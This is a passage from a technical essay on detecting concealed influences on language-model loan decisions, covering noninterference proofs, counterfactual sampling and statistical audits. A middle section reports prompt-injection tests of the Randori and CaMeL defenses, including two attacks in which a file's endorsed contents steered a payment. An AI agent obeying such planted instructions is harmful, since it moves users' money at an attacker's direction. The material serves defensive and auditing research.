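| With the note | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Without the note | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The note affects only whether the program finishes, which the weaker condition is supposed to allow. The program passes, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But among runs that finish, the approval rate is 100 percent with the note and 50 percent without it, so conditioning on termination makes an effect on finishing look like an effect on the decision.

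An exception for runs that never finish is poorly suited to loan decisions, but the theorem limits how large the effects it allows can be. The total variation distance between the two distributions of visible results is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the example, both the distance and this average are 0.25. If 1 percent of runs fail to finish, with or without the note, the note can change the approval probability by at most 1 percentage point. If the program always finishes, the note cannot change the approval probability at all.

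### How the proof works

The proof uses an imaginary version of the program that skips each computation as soon as it involves data hidden from the observer, and substitutes a blank value. Garby and colleagues prove three facts about it:

1. It produces each visible result at least as often as the real program does, because it cannot get stuck in the hidden steps.
2. It has the same distribution for both starting points, because it does not use the data that differ.
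3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

The distribution of the skipping version is therefore the ω that the definition requires.

The method builds on stripping, a technique that *Secure Information Flow via Stripping and Fast Simulation* (Alpízar, 2011) applies to several simpler languages, including a probabilistic one. In the simplest case, one can delete the hidden steps from the program's text before running it. This is impossible in LLMbda because the model may write new code while the program is running, so the hidden steps have to be skipped during the run.

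The proof assistant Lean checked all of the theorems. Garby and colleagues also used Lean to write the interpreter, the software that runs LLMbda programs and calls the model, and proved that it behaves as the theory describes. A proof about an idealized program alone would not rule out mistakes in the software that people use.

The theorem assumes that the probability of each reply depends only on the conversation. If a hosted model secretly kept a memory of other conversations, the note could reach the decision by a route that the labels do not cover. The theorem also assumes that developers label the data correctly, but it requires no assumptions about how the model was trained or whether it follows instructions.

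*PerMIT* (2026) uses a similar approach for agents with long-term memory. It treats the protected model as an arbitrary function of its input and random draws. The model receives only endorsed memories, and a Lean proof shows that, under stated conditions on the deployment and starting state, changing the untrusted memories does not change the record of the model's actions.

### Results on banking tasks

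Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori to find out whether such strict tracking is practical. A language model first writes a program for the user's task and tries it out on made-up data, so error messages caused by untrusted data cannot influence how the program is written. The program then runs on the real data with label checks on.

They tested Randori on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in data that agents read. There are 16 tasks and 9 attacks, and they ran every combination three times with each of three models. They also tested CaMeL, an earlier defense that tracks labels, with its policy checks on and off. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

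| Agent | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 65% |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 54% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 38% | 38% |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without checks, and nearly twice as many as CaMeL with checks. Randori's policies are somewhat less strict than CaMeL's, which may explain part of the gap. There were only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more.

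Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks, but this is weaker evidence for the value of labels than it seems. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that a program written for the user's task would not contain, so it would usually fail without any label checks. In the other 47 combinations, Randori resisted 421 of 423 attacks, but CaMeL resisted 279 of 282 even with its checks off. The benchmark therefore measures the drawbacks of label checks better than the protection they add.

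Both successful attacks involved a task in which the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file's contents. The agent's program had endorsed those contents, so whoever wrote the file could determine the payment. Garby and colleagues consider this a general limit of information-flow defenses. A label can record that a payment request came from a file, but not whether the request is genuine.

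### Permitted influence as part of the definition

Many agents have to use untrusted text, for instance to summarize it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, propose a definition that allows for this. It has three ingredients: a bad event, such as the agent choosing a forbidden action; a function L that extracts the information the agent is allowed to use; and a tolerance ε. Let o be any text that an attacker could supply and o₀ a harmless text. The agent satisfies the definition if, for a given distribution of tasks,

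|Pr(bad event given o) − Pr(bad event given o₀)| ≤ ε whenever L(o) = L(o₀)

L has the same role as φ in delimited release, but this definition concerns the probability of one event instead of the whole output distribution. It also allows small effects. In the running example, the event is approval and L contains everything in the file except the note. The difference is 0.2, so the model fails for any ε below 0.2.

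Alpay and Alpay tested several defenses on two small Qwen3 models, with 48 attacked runs per defense. Marking untrusted text with delimiters and telling the model to treat it as data did not help. The bad event happened in 21 runs with the delimiters and 18 without any defense, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It never happened when the software removed the forbidden content before the model could read it.

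The second result is unsurprising, because the test looked for exact strings that had been removed from the models' input. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that finding no violations does not certify noninterference, since a model could reveal the same information in different words. But the comparison illustrates why the proofs concern what reaches the model. Removing text does not rely on the model to follow an instruction to disregard it.

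### Data that the model is allowed to read

For the lender, the most useful application may be to enforce its disclosed rule that age matters only through whether the applicant is over 60. Its software could calculate the answer from the date of birth and pass only that answer to the model. Let S be the applicant's age, φ(s, x) the answer, and M the model's output distribution for the prompt it receives. The whole system then has the distribution

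P(s, x) = M(φ(s, x), x)

Two ages with the same φ produce the same prompt, and so the same output distribution. This is delimited release, and it holds for any model M, including one that would discriminate by exact age if the prompt contained it. LLMbda's labels can help enforce this design, with one endorsement for the answer to "over 60?"

The guarantee requires that the remaining inputs x contain no other trace of age. If the file lists the year the applicant left school, the model can estimate their age. Removing every such clue may also remove information that the lender legitimately needs, such as how long the applicant has been employed.

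Once the model has legitimately read something, the theorem does not limit what the model does with it. Suppose the lender needs a bank statement in the file to assess the applicant's debts, and the statement also shows the applicant's payments to the sister company. The decision then carries the statement's label whether the model considered only the debts, favored the sister company's customers, or ignored the statement. Splitting the statement into separately labeled lines would not help if all the lines went into the same prompt, because the reply would inherit all their labels.

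## Where the definitions break for language models

Labels on the surrounding software don't track what happens inside the model, so an auditor also has to apply the definitions to the model itself. This is difficult for four reasons. Any change of wording changes the output distribution, probabilities don't determine what would have happened in a single case, text has no separate field for the factor, and nobody can observe the full distribution over possible letters. Model servers also add variation, even with sampling turned off.

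### Every change of wording has an effect

Probabilistic noninterference requires exactly the same output distribution for every value of the factor. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a theorem that all but rules this out for transformers. It concerns the final hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes at the last token of a prompt and then converts into scores for the next token. Let h(p, θ) be this state for the prompt p and the model's weights θ. Suppose the weights start at random values from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and developers then train the model with any finite number of standard gradient steps. With probability 1,

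h(p, θ) ≠ h(q, θ) for any two different prompts p and q

The proof has four steps:

1. Fix two prompts and let d(θ) be the squared distance between their final hidden states. Every component of the transformer is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around each point. Combinations of such functions are also real-analytic, so d is too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A single choice of weights with d(θ) > 0 therefore rules out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network simply passes that token through. If they differ earlier, one part of the network copies the first mismatched token to the end.
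3. Random starting weights avoid a set of measure zero with probability 1. There are only finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length, so this holds for all pairs at once.
4. Each training step is also a real-analytic function of the weights. It can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without, except on another set of measure zero. The trained weights therefore still avoid collisions with probability 1.

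Someone can design a model so that different prompts collide, meaning they produce the same hidden state. For example, if two tokens have identical embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them), prompts that differ only in those tokens collide.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched existing models for collisions, in which two prompts produce the same final state. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, encyclopedia articles and code, compared about 5 billion pairs and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and compared 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions in this test, or in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered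 97.5 percent of ten-token prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

A difference in hidden states almost surely reaches the output, according to a proof sketched in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026). The function from the weights to the next-token probabilities is also real-analytic, so it is again enough to find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different probabilities. The proof uses weights that give the prompts different most likely next tokens.

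Their experiments illustrate how an instruction can influence a model's output even when it is irrelevant to the task. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then searched for the instruction that best explained the numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the search found one that named the right animal.

Any change to the note changes the model's output distribution, but so does a typo in the applicant's street name. Strict noninterference therefore fails in both cases, and an auditor can't tell from the failure whether the note matters.

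The problem remains if we look only at the decision. The approval probability is a real-analytic function of the weights, and the weights that Hu, Koyejo and Potts construct also give the two prompts different probabilities for a chosen token, which could be "approve". In exact arithmetic, the two approval probabilities therefore almost surely differ, though perhaps only in the tenth decimal place.

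Rounding and sampling settings can make the distributions of decisions equal even when the concealed factor still changes the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding turns approval probabilities of 0.7 and 0.55 into two certain approvals, which hides a 15-percentage-point effect. It also turns 0.51 and 0.49 into opposite decisions. Top-p sampling, a common setting that discards unlikely tokens, can also hide a difference. If it keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90 percent probability, approval probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92 both become 1.

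The best available fix is to set a tolerance, ε. The factor then counts as an influence on a file only if it changes the approval probability by more than ε. When there are more than two outcomes, the total variation distance between the outcome distributions must exceed ε.

An auditor can choose ε by measuring the effect of edits that should not matter. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) finds that when a language model judges whether a passage is biased, errors that leave the passage's meaning unchanged can change the verdict from "neutral" to "biased". The auditor should call the note an influence only if its effect is clearly larger than that of such edits.

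The test's results also vary between runs. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) repeated its baseline runs with new random draws, and the results moved by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average across three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 18 points for the influences under study. This noise limits what the test can detect, but it would shrink with more runs, so we can't use it to decide how large an effect is acceptable.

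A tolerance also differs from exact equality in that neighboring values can all pass while distant ones fail. Suppose the approval probability falls by 1 percentage point for every year of age between 30 and 60. Each pair of neighboring ages is within a tolerance of 2 points, but a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old differ by 30 points. An auditor therefore has to compare distant values directly. Small effects can also add up across many decisions. An effect of 1 point on each of 100,000 files changes the expected number of approvals by 1,000.

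### Whether the note changed one decision

The model approved a loan for an applicant whose file contained the note. Its approval probabilities, 0.7 with the note and 0.5 without it, don't determine whether it would have denied this applicant without the note, because they don't determine how the random draws in the two situations correspond.

Let a be the probability that the model would approve both with and without the note. Then it approves only with the note with probability 0.7 − a, and only without it with probability 0.5 − a. The note changes the decision in both of these cases, so the share of changed decisions is

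(0.7 − a) + (0.5 − a) = 1.2 − 2a

The value of a cannot exceed 0.5, the smaller of the two approval probabilities. It also cannot be below 0.2, because otherwise the probabilities of the cases with at least one approval, which add up to 1.2 − a, would exceed 1. The share of changed decisions is therefore between 20 and 80 percent. Each row of this table is a different coupling, and all of them fit the same approval rates:

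| Coupling | Approve both | Only with note | Only without note | Deny both | Decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 20% |
| Independent draws | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Least agreement | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 80% |

More runs of each version cannot narrow this range, because they would only confirm the figures of 0.7 and 0.5. Tian and Pearl derive bounds of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) and show that they are sharp, meaning that frequencies alone cannot improve on them. Their "probability of necessity and sufficiency" is the "only with note" column, which here lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The range reduces to a single value if we assume that the note never turns an approval into a denial, because the "only without note" column is then zero and only the first row remains.

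For the applicant who got the loan, the chance that the note was necessary is between 0.2/0.7 and 0.5/0.7, or 29 and 71 percent. For an applicant who was denied with the note in the file, the chance that they would have been approved without it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because the "only without note" column ranges from 0 to 0.3 and the total probability of denial with the note is 0.3.

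The problem is less serious for strong influences. If a hidden phrase lowers the approval probability from 0.99 to 0.02, it changes between 97 and 99 percent of decisions under any coupling.

### Fixing the random draws by convention

Researchers who want a single answer usually use a convention called *Gumbel-max sampling*. For each token in the vocabulary, the system draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. It adds this number to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. It also separates the randomness from the model's computation, so an auditor can save the random numbers, remove the note and regenerate the decision with the same numbers.

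If the decision is a single token, this gives the first row of the table. Removing the note lowers the score of "approve" relative to "deny" while the random numbers stay the same, so it can turn an approval into a denial but never the reverse. The general property is *counterfactual stability*, which means that an outcome can change only to one that has become more likely relative to the original. In a two-token example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024), a model that picked token A when A's probability was 0.6 must also pick A when that probability rises to 0.7.

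Chatzi and colleagues use the method to ask how a text would have continued after a small edit. In one story, Captain Lyra finds a legendary island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed the name to Maeve and kept the random numbers. The new version begins with the same words but ends with the captain reunited with a lost love. Across 2,000 prompts and two models, they found that reusing the random numbers kept the new text closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

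In another experiment, researchers had a model invent census records and then changed each person's sex. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing them would not have revealed any effect of sex. Yet the change left most men's incomes the same or lower, and most women's the same or higher.

The random numbers used to generate an old decision letter may be lost. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to sample random numbers consistent with an existing text, which gives a range of possible alternatives rather than one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses saved or recovered random numbers to rewrite student work as if it had received a different score.

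None of this makes the convention correct. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that sharing random numbers changes how outputs are paired but not the distribution of either output. Experiments on the outputs therefore can't show which coupling is right.

Using the lender's actual sampler instead can make the result depend on arbitrary details, such as the order in which the sampler lists the outcomes. Suppose there is a third outcome, "refer", which sends the file to a human. With the note, the probabilities of approval, denial and referral are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Without it, they are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A standard sampler lays the outcomes end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number and picks the outcome it lands on. If the random number is the same with and without the note, the note changes 40 percent of decisions in the order approve,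 deny, refer, but 20 percent in the order approve, refer, deny. Gumbel-max sampling, which does not depend on the order, gives 23 percent.

Ravfogel and colleagues avoid the dependence on order for this reason. They show that if a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to each score and has to match softmax, the noise must be Gumbel when there are more than two options. But they acknowledge that other kinds of sampler can also satisfy counterfactual stability and may give different answers. Chatzi and colleagues cite an argument that even stability must be justified for each application.

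Longer outputs weaken the method further. Once two letters diverge, the same random numbers apply to unrelated words. If the decisions come at different positions, they depend on different random numbers, and the share of changed decisions can rise well above the minimum.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that counterfactuals should match actions by meaning rather than by token. In their example, a model playing a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. If the animal had been a lion, option 2 would have meant facing it. Token-level matching makes option 2 more likely in the lion case, although the model's first choice was cautious. Their method instead classifies actions as cautious or courageous and carries that classification over. Applied to loans, it would match approvals with approvals, whichever letters stand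 for them. Gumbel-max sampling applied directly to the decision again gives 20 percent.

For an individual complaint, an auditor can most defensibly say that the note raised the chance of approval from 50 to 70 percent. An auditor who also gives the probability that the note changed the outcome should report the whole range or state which coupling the figure assumes.

### No separate slot for the factor

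The notation P(s, x) assumes that someone can change s without changing x. This is easy in a program with a variable for the applicant's age group, but a language model reads a loan file as a single text, and information about age may be spread across it.

If the factor is the literal note, an auditor can delete it, but this also shortens the file and may change the emphasis on whatever comes next. A useful control is a neutral note of similar length, such as one recording when the branch opened the file. Suppose the approval probability is 0.5 with no note, 0.56 with the neutral note and 0.7 with the real one. Then 6 of the 20 percentage points come from having any note at all, and only 14 come from the real note's content.

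Concepts such as gender or ethnicity are harder to isolate. Replacing "Neil" with another first name may change the applicant's apparent gender, ethnicity, age and social class, as well as the number of tokens. Some versions of the gender test by Arcuschin and colleagues swapped pronouns, others changed "Neil" to "Neila", and others added explicit markers such as "male Director". For the same model and hiring task, the measured advantage for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points across the versions that counted as unverbalized biases. Sampling error may explain some of the spread, but these edits are also different interventions.

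*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each demographic group, which helps separate the effect of the group from the effect of a particular name. If one name raises a score and the other lowers it, the group is a poor explanation for the changes. However, two names are a small sample for estimating how much the effect varies among names within a group.

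Edits can also give a person an unlikely combination of traits. In the pair of loan files about religious affiliation, the applicant was named Miguel Garcia and had a Hindu affiliation. Such a person could exist, but a model might respond to the combination rather than to the religion. Arcuschin and colleagues use another language model to filter out concepts whose edits change too much else, though they acknowledge that odd combinations still occur.

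If an auditor makes the edit more realistic by also changing the applicant's name, school and place of birth to fit the new religion, the result measures the combined effect of all these changes, not of religion alone. Chatzi and colleagues distinguish these two measurements in their census experiment. For the *direct effect* of sex on income, they held fixed everything else that came before income in the record. For the *total effect*, they let the model regenerate the attributes between sex and income, such as occupation. The total effect varied more from person to person.

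Strict noninterference also covers implausible files, but an auditor usually wants to know about files the lender might receive. A convincing test therefore needs several wordings of each edit, neutral edits for comparison, and a report of how much the results vary. If the effect appears with only one wording, the auditor has found an influence of that wording, which may have little to do with the concept.

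### Too many possible letters

Checking noninterference for the complete output requires comparing distributions over whole texts. A manageable number of runs can estimate the probabilities of two possible decisions, but the probabilities of whole texts are much harder to estimate because the same text may never appear twice.

Suppose a model writing a decision letter reaches 100 points where two words are equally likely, and each combination of words produces a different letter. It could then write 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, equally likely letters, and an auditor would need on the order of 10¹⁵ runs before the same letter was likely to appear twice. With far fewer runs, the letters would probably all be different, both with the note and without it. This would be true whether the two distributions were identical or had no letter in common, so an auditor who treated the letters as arbitrary strings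 could not tell these cases apart.

An auditor with access to the model's probabilities needs to sample far fewer letters. The auditor can sample a letter written with the note, calculate its probability under both versions of the file, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The average over many letters estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and no letter has to appear twice. Hu, Koyejo and Potts use the same quantity to find hidden instructions. On 500 number lists held out from the search, the average negative log-probability was 0.410 under the instruction that produced the lists and 0.523 with no instruction.

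However, this brings back the problem of irrelevant wording. The divergence is positive for practically any edit, and a large value might mean only that the letters open with a different greeting. To find out whether a difference matters, an auditor has to replace each letter with a summary, and every summary leaves something out:

| Summary | What an auditor can compare | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
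| The decision | Approval rates | Interest rate, conditions, reasons and tone |
| Reasons given, as classified by a reader or another model | How often each reason appears | Nuance, and any reason outside the categories |
| A score for tone or length | Average scores | What the letter says |
| The log-probability ratio | Overall size of the difference | What the difference is about |

For the first three, approval rates can show that the note has an influence but can't rule one out. Each letter determines its decision, so if the approval probabilities differ by 0.2, the total variation distance between the letters' distributions is at least 0.2. If the approval rates are equal, the note has no effect on approval, but it might still raise the interest rate from 5 to 9 percent.

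Pona and colleagues recommend categories fine enough to show important differences but coarse enough to interpret. In an audit, very fine categories also leave too few examples in each one. They allow either an expert or another language model to define the categories. For an audit, it seems safer to fix the categories before looking at the results, because an auditor who tries enough sets of categories is likely to find one that shows a difference by chance.

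### Variation at temperature zero

Many servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. On those servers, an auditor cannot prove influence from a single pair of runs and still has to work with probabilities.

Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 twice leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

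A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order in which the server's chips add numbers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting small differences spread through the network and eventually change the output. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but a customer can't choose which batch a request joins. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the variation doesn't come from the sampler.

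Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this in small open models. They compared a model's top choice at 32,640 positions when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. With a common 16-bit number format, the choice changed at 62 positions, or 0.19 percent. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. At all 62 positions, the top two tokens' scores were within 0.05 of each other. For a one-token decision between "approve" and "deny", a gap that small means an approval probability between about 48.8 and 51.2 percent. Without the note, the running example has an approval probability of exactly 50 percent, so the other requests in the batch could determine the decision.

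Even a small rate of token changes can have a large effect on a long text, because one changed token can alter everything after it. On school math problems, 53.8 percent of a model's answers had at least one difference between the two batch sizes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reduced this to 38.1 percent by training the model to prefer its top choice more clearly, but this lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

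They also found that the variation can vanish by accident. One model gave identical results at every batch size they tested with 512-token texts, but not with 384-token texts. An auditor who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

More precise 32-bit arithmetic eliminated the changes in their test but used roughly twice the memory and computation. Another remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving frameworks have begun to adopt it. But an applicant or outside auditor may be unable to tell whether a lender's provider uses it.

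In information-flow security, other customers' requests are inputs that can affect the applicant's decision. This is interference between users in Goguen and Meseguer's original sense. Raising the temperature does not necessarily remove the interference, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the variation as a shift in the token probabilities themselves. The size of that shift could reveal something about the provider's hardware or workload.

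The practical repair is to measure how often decisions change when the file stays the same. *Instability Floors* (2026) calls this rate the floor and warns against reading the share of changed decisions as the size of an effect. The arithmetic is simple for independent runs. If the approval probabilities are p and q, two runs with different files disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same file disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two rates from the first leaves

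(p − q)²

If changing the note shifts the approval rate between 0.7 and 0.5, the decisions differ in 50 percent of pairs when the note is changed and in 46 percent of pairs, on average, when nothing is changed. The excess is only 4 percentage points because it equals the square of the real effect (0.2² = 0.04). Comparing the approval rates directly gives the full 20 points.

*Instability Floors* also recommends mixing the two kinds of run in random order and recording the time of each run. If an auditor ran all the files with the note at night and all the others during the day, a difference in the server's workload could look like an effect of the note.

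## Turning the definitions into tests of a system seen only from outside

An outside auditor can often only submit files to a lender's system and read the answers. If the system might remember earlier requests, the auditor can never be certain whether the note has an influence. If every request starts afresh, the auditor can run enough tests to make a false alarm very unlikely and to put an upper bound on any undetected influence.

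### Two impossibility theorems

Tschantz and colleagues consider an analyst who can choose some of a system's inputs and observe its outputs, but cannot look inside it or return it to an earlier state. They call an analysis sound if its positive findings are never wrong, and they prove two theorems:

- No analysis that ever reports interference is sound.
- No analysis that ever reports noninterference is sound, provided that the factor and the visible output can each take at least two values.

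Both theorems apply even if the system is deterministic and the analyst sees every input and output.

A report of interference can be wrong, because any outputs that lead an analysis to report it could also come from a system that plays back those outputs regardless of its inputs. Suppose an auditor submits a file with the note to a lender's website and gets an approval, then submits the same file without the note and gets a denial. The auditor would be wrong to conclude that the note made the difference if the website approves its first request and denies its second whatever the files contain.

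Suppose that both requests were approved and the auditor reports that the note has no influence. Another possible website would give the same two approvals when the first file contains the note, but would have denied that file without it. The auditor saw only one history and cannot go back to try the other.

The first problem does not arise with a fixed model that has no memory of earlier requests. The playback website's behavior depends on which request came first, and a system that starts every request from the same state has no record of that. One pair of runs can then prove influence in a deterministic program, but testing a model that samples its answers takes many runs of each version and still carries a small risk of error.

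Fresh starts are less useful for proving that the note has no influence, because the model might use it only in a file that nobody tried.

The auditor also has to check that the model is fixed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test of whether a model offered over the internet behaves identically to a reference copy. The two might differ because the provider has compressed the model, trained it further, added hidden instructions or replaced it. The auditor must be able to run the reference copy, and an applicant is unlikely to have one. Submitting the two versions of a file in random order guards against changes in server workload and also gives some protection against a change of model halfway through.

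### Random assignment and the permutation test

Outsiders cannot reset the memory of Google's advertising system. But interference is a causal effect, so Tschantz and colleagues could study it with a randomized experiment. They used separate browsers, each with its own cookies, to simulate separate users.

In one experiment, the researchers started ten browsers at once and randomly chose five to visit car-related websites while the other five waited. All ten then loaded a page of the *Times of India* up to ten times, and the page showed five Google text ads each time. The researchers repeated this 20 times with new browsers and collected 9,832 ads.

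For each of the 20 runs, they counted the ads with words such as "bmw" or "vehicle" and subtracted the waiting group's total from the other group's. They then used a *permutation test* to check whether chance could explain the difference. If visiting car websites had no effect, the browsers would have received the same ads whichever group they were in, so the group labels would be arbitrary. There are 252 ways to divide ten browsers into two groups of five. The *p-value* is the share of these divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result *significant* if the p-value is below 0.05.

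When the real division gives the largest difference, the p-value is 1/252, or 0.004. This happened in 13 of the 20 runs, and 18 runs were significant. But when the researchers recorded only whether each browser had received any car ad, none of the runs was significant.

A permutation test requires no theory of how Google selects ads, and it allows for browsers affecting one another. Browsers did affect one another in a separate experiment, where those running alone received 37 different ads and those running alongside seven others received 25. Many standard tests, including the chi-squared test, assume that observations are independent. The chi-squared test, which treated each ad as a separate observation, gave a significant result in all 20 runs. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with no browser visiting car websites, it still gave 12 significant results in 20 runs. In those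 runs, each permutation test gave one, the number expected from a 5 percent error rate.

An auditor of a language model could make the same mistake by treating every sentence of a decision letter as a separate observation. The sentences in one letter depend on each other, so the auditor should count each letter once.

### An influence missing from the disclosed account

Google's Ad Settings page showed users the interests that Google had inferred about them. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) tested whether a browsing history could affect the ads without appearing on that page.

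The researchers ran 1,000 browsers in 100 blocks of ten. In each block, five randomly chosen browsers visited the top 100 websites about substance abuse while the other five waited. Ads change over time, so the permutation test shuffled labels only within each block. The researchers trained a classifier on the ads 900 of the browsers received instead of choosing keywords themselves. They then used it to predict which group each of the other 100 belonged to. It was right 81 percent of the time, and the test gave a p-value below 0.00005.

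Browsers that had visited the websites received ads for one rehabilitation center 3,309 times, and the other browsers never received them. The Ad Settings page listed no interests for any of the browsers. This is concealed influence in the sense used here, because the browsing history affected the ads and the settings page did not reveal it. The center's own website was among the 100 visited, so the ads may have resulted from the ordinary practice of advertising to past visitors. The researchers could not tell whether Google or an advertiser was responsible.

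Another of their experiments shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. In May 2014, Google showed ads for a service offering "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to browsers whose gender was set to male and 318 times to those set to female. By July, the total had fallen from 2,170 to 48, all in the male group, but the overall difference between the ads shown to the two groups was no longer significant.

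A system might also treat an auditor differently from its ordinary users. The researchers note that Google could have stopped using some data when it noticed that their browsers all had the same internet address. Similarly, a lender could send files from a known auditor to a different model.

### Comparing whole responses

An auditor may want to know whether the note changes the rest of the letter as well as the decision. The full distribution over possible letters is out of reach, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare letters by meaning. Their method, *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, has four steps:

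1. Sample k responses to the original prompt and k responses to the changed prompt.
2. Use a separate model to convert each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Calculate how similar the original responses are to each other, and how similar they are to the changed ones.
3. Measure the distance between these two sets of similarity scores. If the change to the prompt has no effect, the original responses should resemble the changed ones about as much as they resemble each other.
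4. Pool the 2k responses, divide them at random into two groups of k, and repeat the calculation. If c out of B random divisions give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B).

The random divisions reuse the same responses, so they need no more model runs. The test shuffles responses instead of similarity scores because two scores that share a response are not independent.

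Rauba and colleagues tested the method by asking models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to make little difference and other roles to change the answers. With GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect. Of the other roles, "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a reviewer for a machine-learning conference) had a significant effect, but "child" and "robot from the future" did not.

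These results depend heavily on the embedding model. The researchers compared four models and found that three of the eight roles had significant effects with OpenAI's ada-002, which they used for most of their experiments. All eight roles, including "doctor", had significant effects with each of the other three models. The choice of distance measure also mattered. Two roles had significant effects with the researchers' usual measure, three with the Wasserstein distance, and all eight with energy distance.

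These results could all be correct. Almost any change to a prompt changes a language model's output distribution, so a sensitive enough test should find an effect for every role. But one cannot tell from a p-value whether the effect is large enough to matter.

The method can also miss important changes. With prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect, and a loan file could easily be longer than that. An embedding might place an approval letter and a denial letter close together if they share most of their wording. It is safer to test the decision directly and use this method for the rest of the letter.

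### A criterion in five parts

To turn the definition of concealed influence into a test, an auditor has to specify five things before seeing any results:

1. *The pairs of inputs.* Each pair consists of two versions of a file, (s₁, x) and (s₂, x), that differ only in the factor.
2. *The output observed.* This is usually the decision, but it could be an interest rate or the reasons in a letter.
3. *The disclosed account.* For a rule stated beforehand, the auditor writes down which differences the rule permits, using the function φ from the section on declassification. For explanations written with the decision, the auditor specifies what counts as revealing the influence and how many of the letters have to do so.
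4. *The tolerance, ε.* Smaller effects count as negligible.
5. *The error rate, α.* This is the highest acceptable probability of reporting a concealed influence when there is none above the tolerance.

The factor then has a concealed influence if, for at least one of the pairs, the disclosed account does not reveal or permit a difference in treatment and

distance between P(s₁, x) and P(s₂, x) > ε

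The distance is the total variation distance, which for two outcomes is the difference in approval probability. The auditor may report a concealed influence only if the evidence meets the error rate α.

For the applicant in the running example, the five parts might be:

| Part | Loan audit |
|---|---|
| Pairs of inputs | This applicant's file with and without the note |
| Output observed | Approved or not approved, at the lender's usual settings |
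| Disclosed account | "We weigh income, debts and repayment history", plus the explanation in each letter |
| Tolerance | 5 percentage points |
| Error rate | 5 percent |

Suppose the auditor runs each version 90 times in random order and gets 63 approvals with the note and 45 without it, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the auditor shuffled the labels on the 180 decisions, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear in about 1 percent of shuffles.

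The difference also has to exceed the 5-point tolerance. Its 90 percent *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 90 percent of experiments, runs from about 8 to 32 points. The whole interval is above the tolerance, so the auditor can report an influence larger than the tolerance. The chance of a wrong report is at most about 5 percent, because the interval lies entirely above the true value in only 5 percent of experiments.

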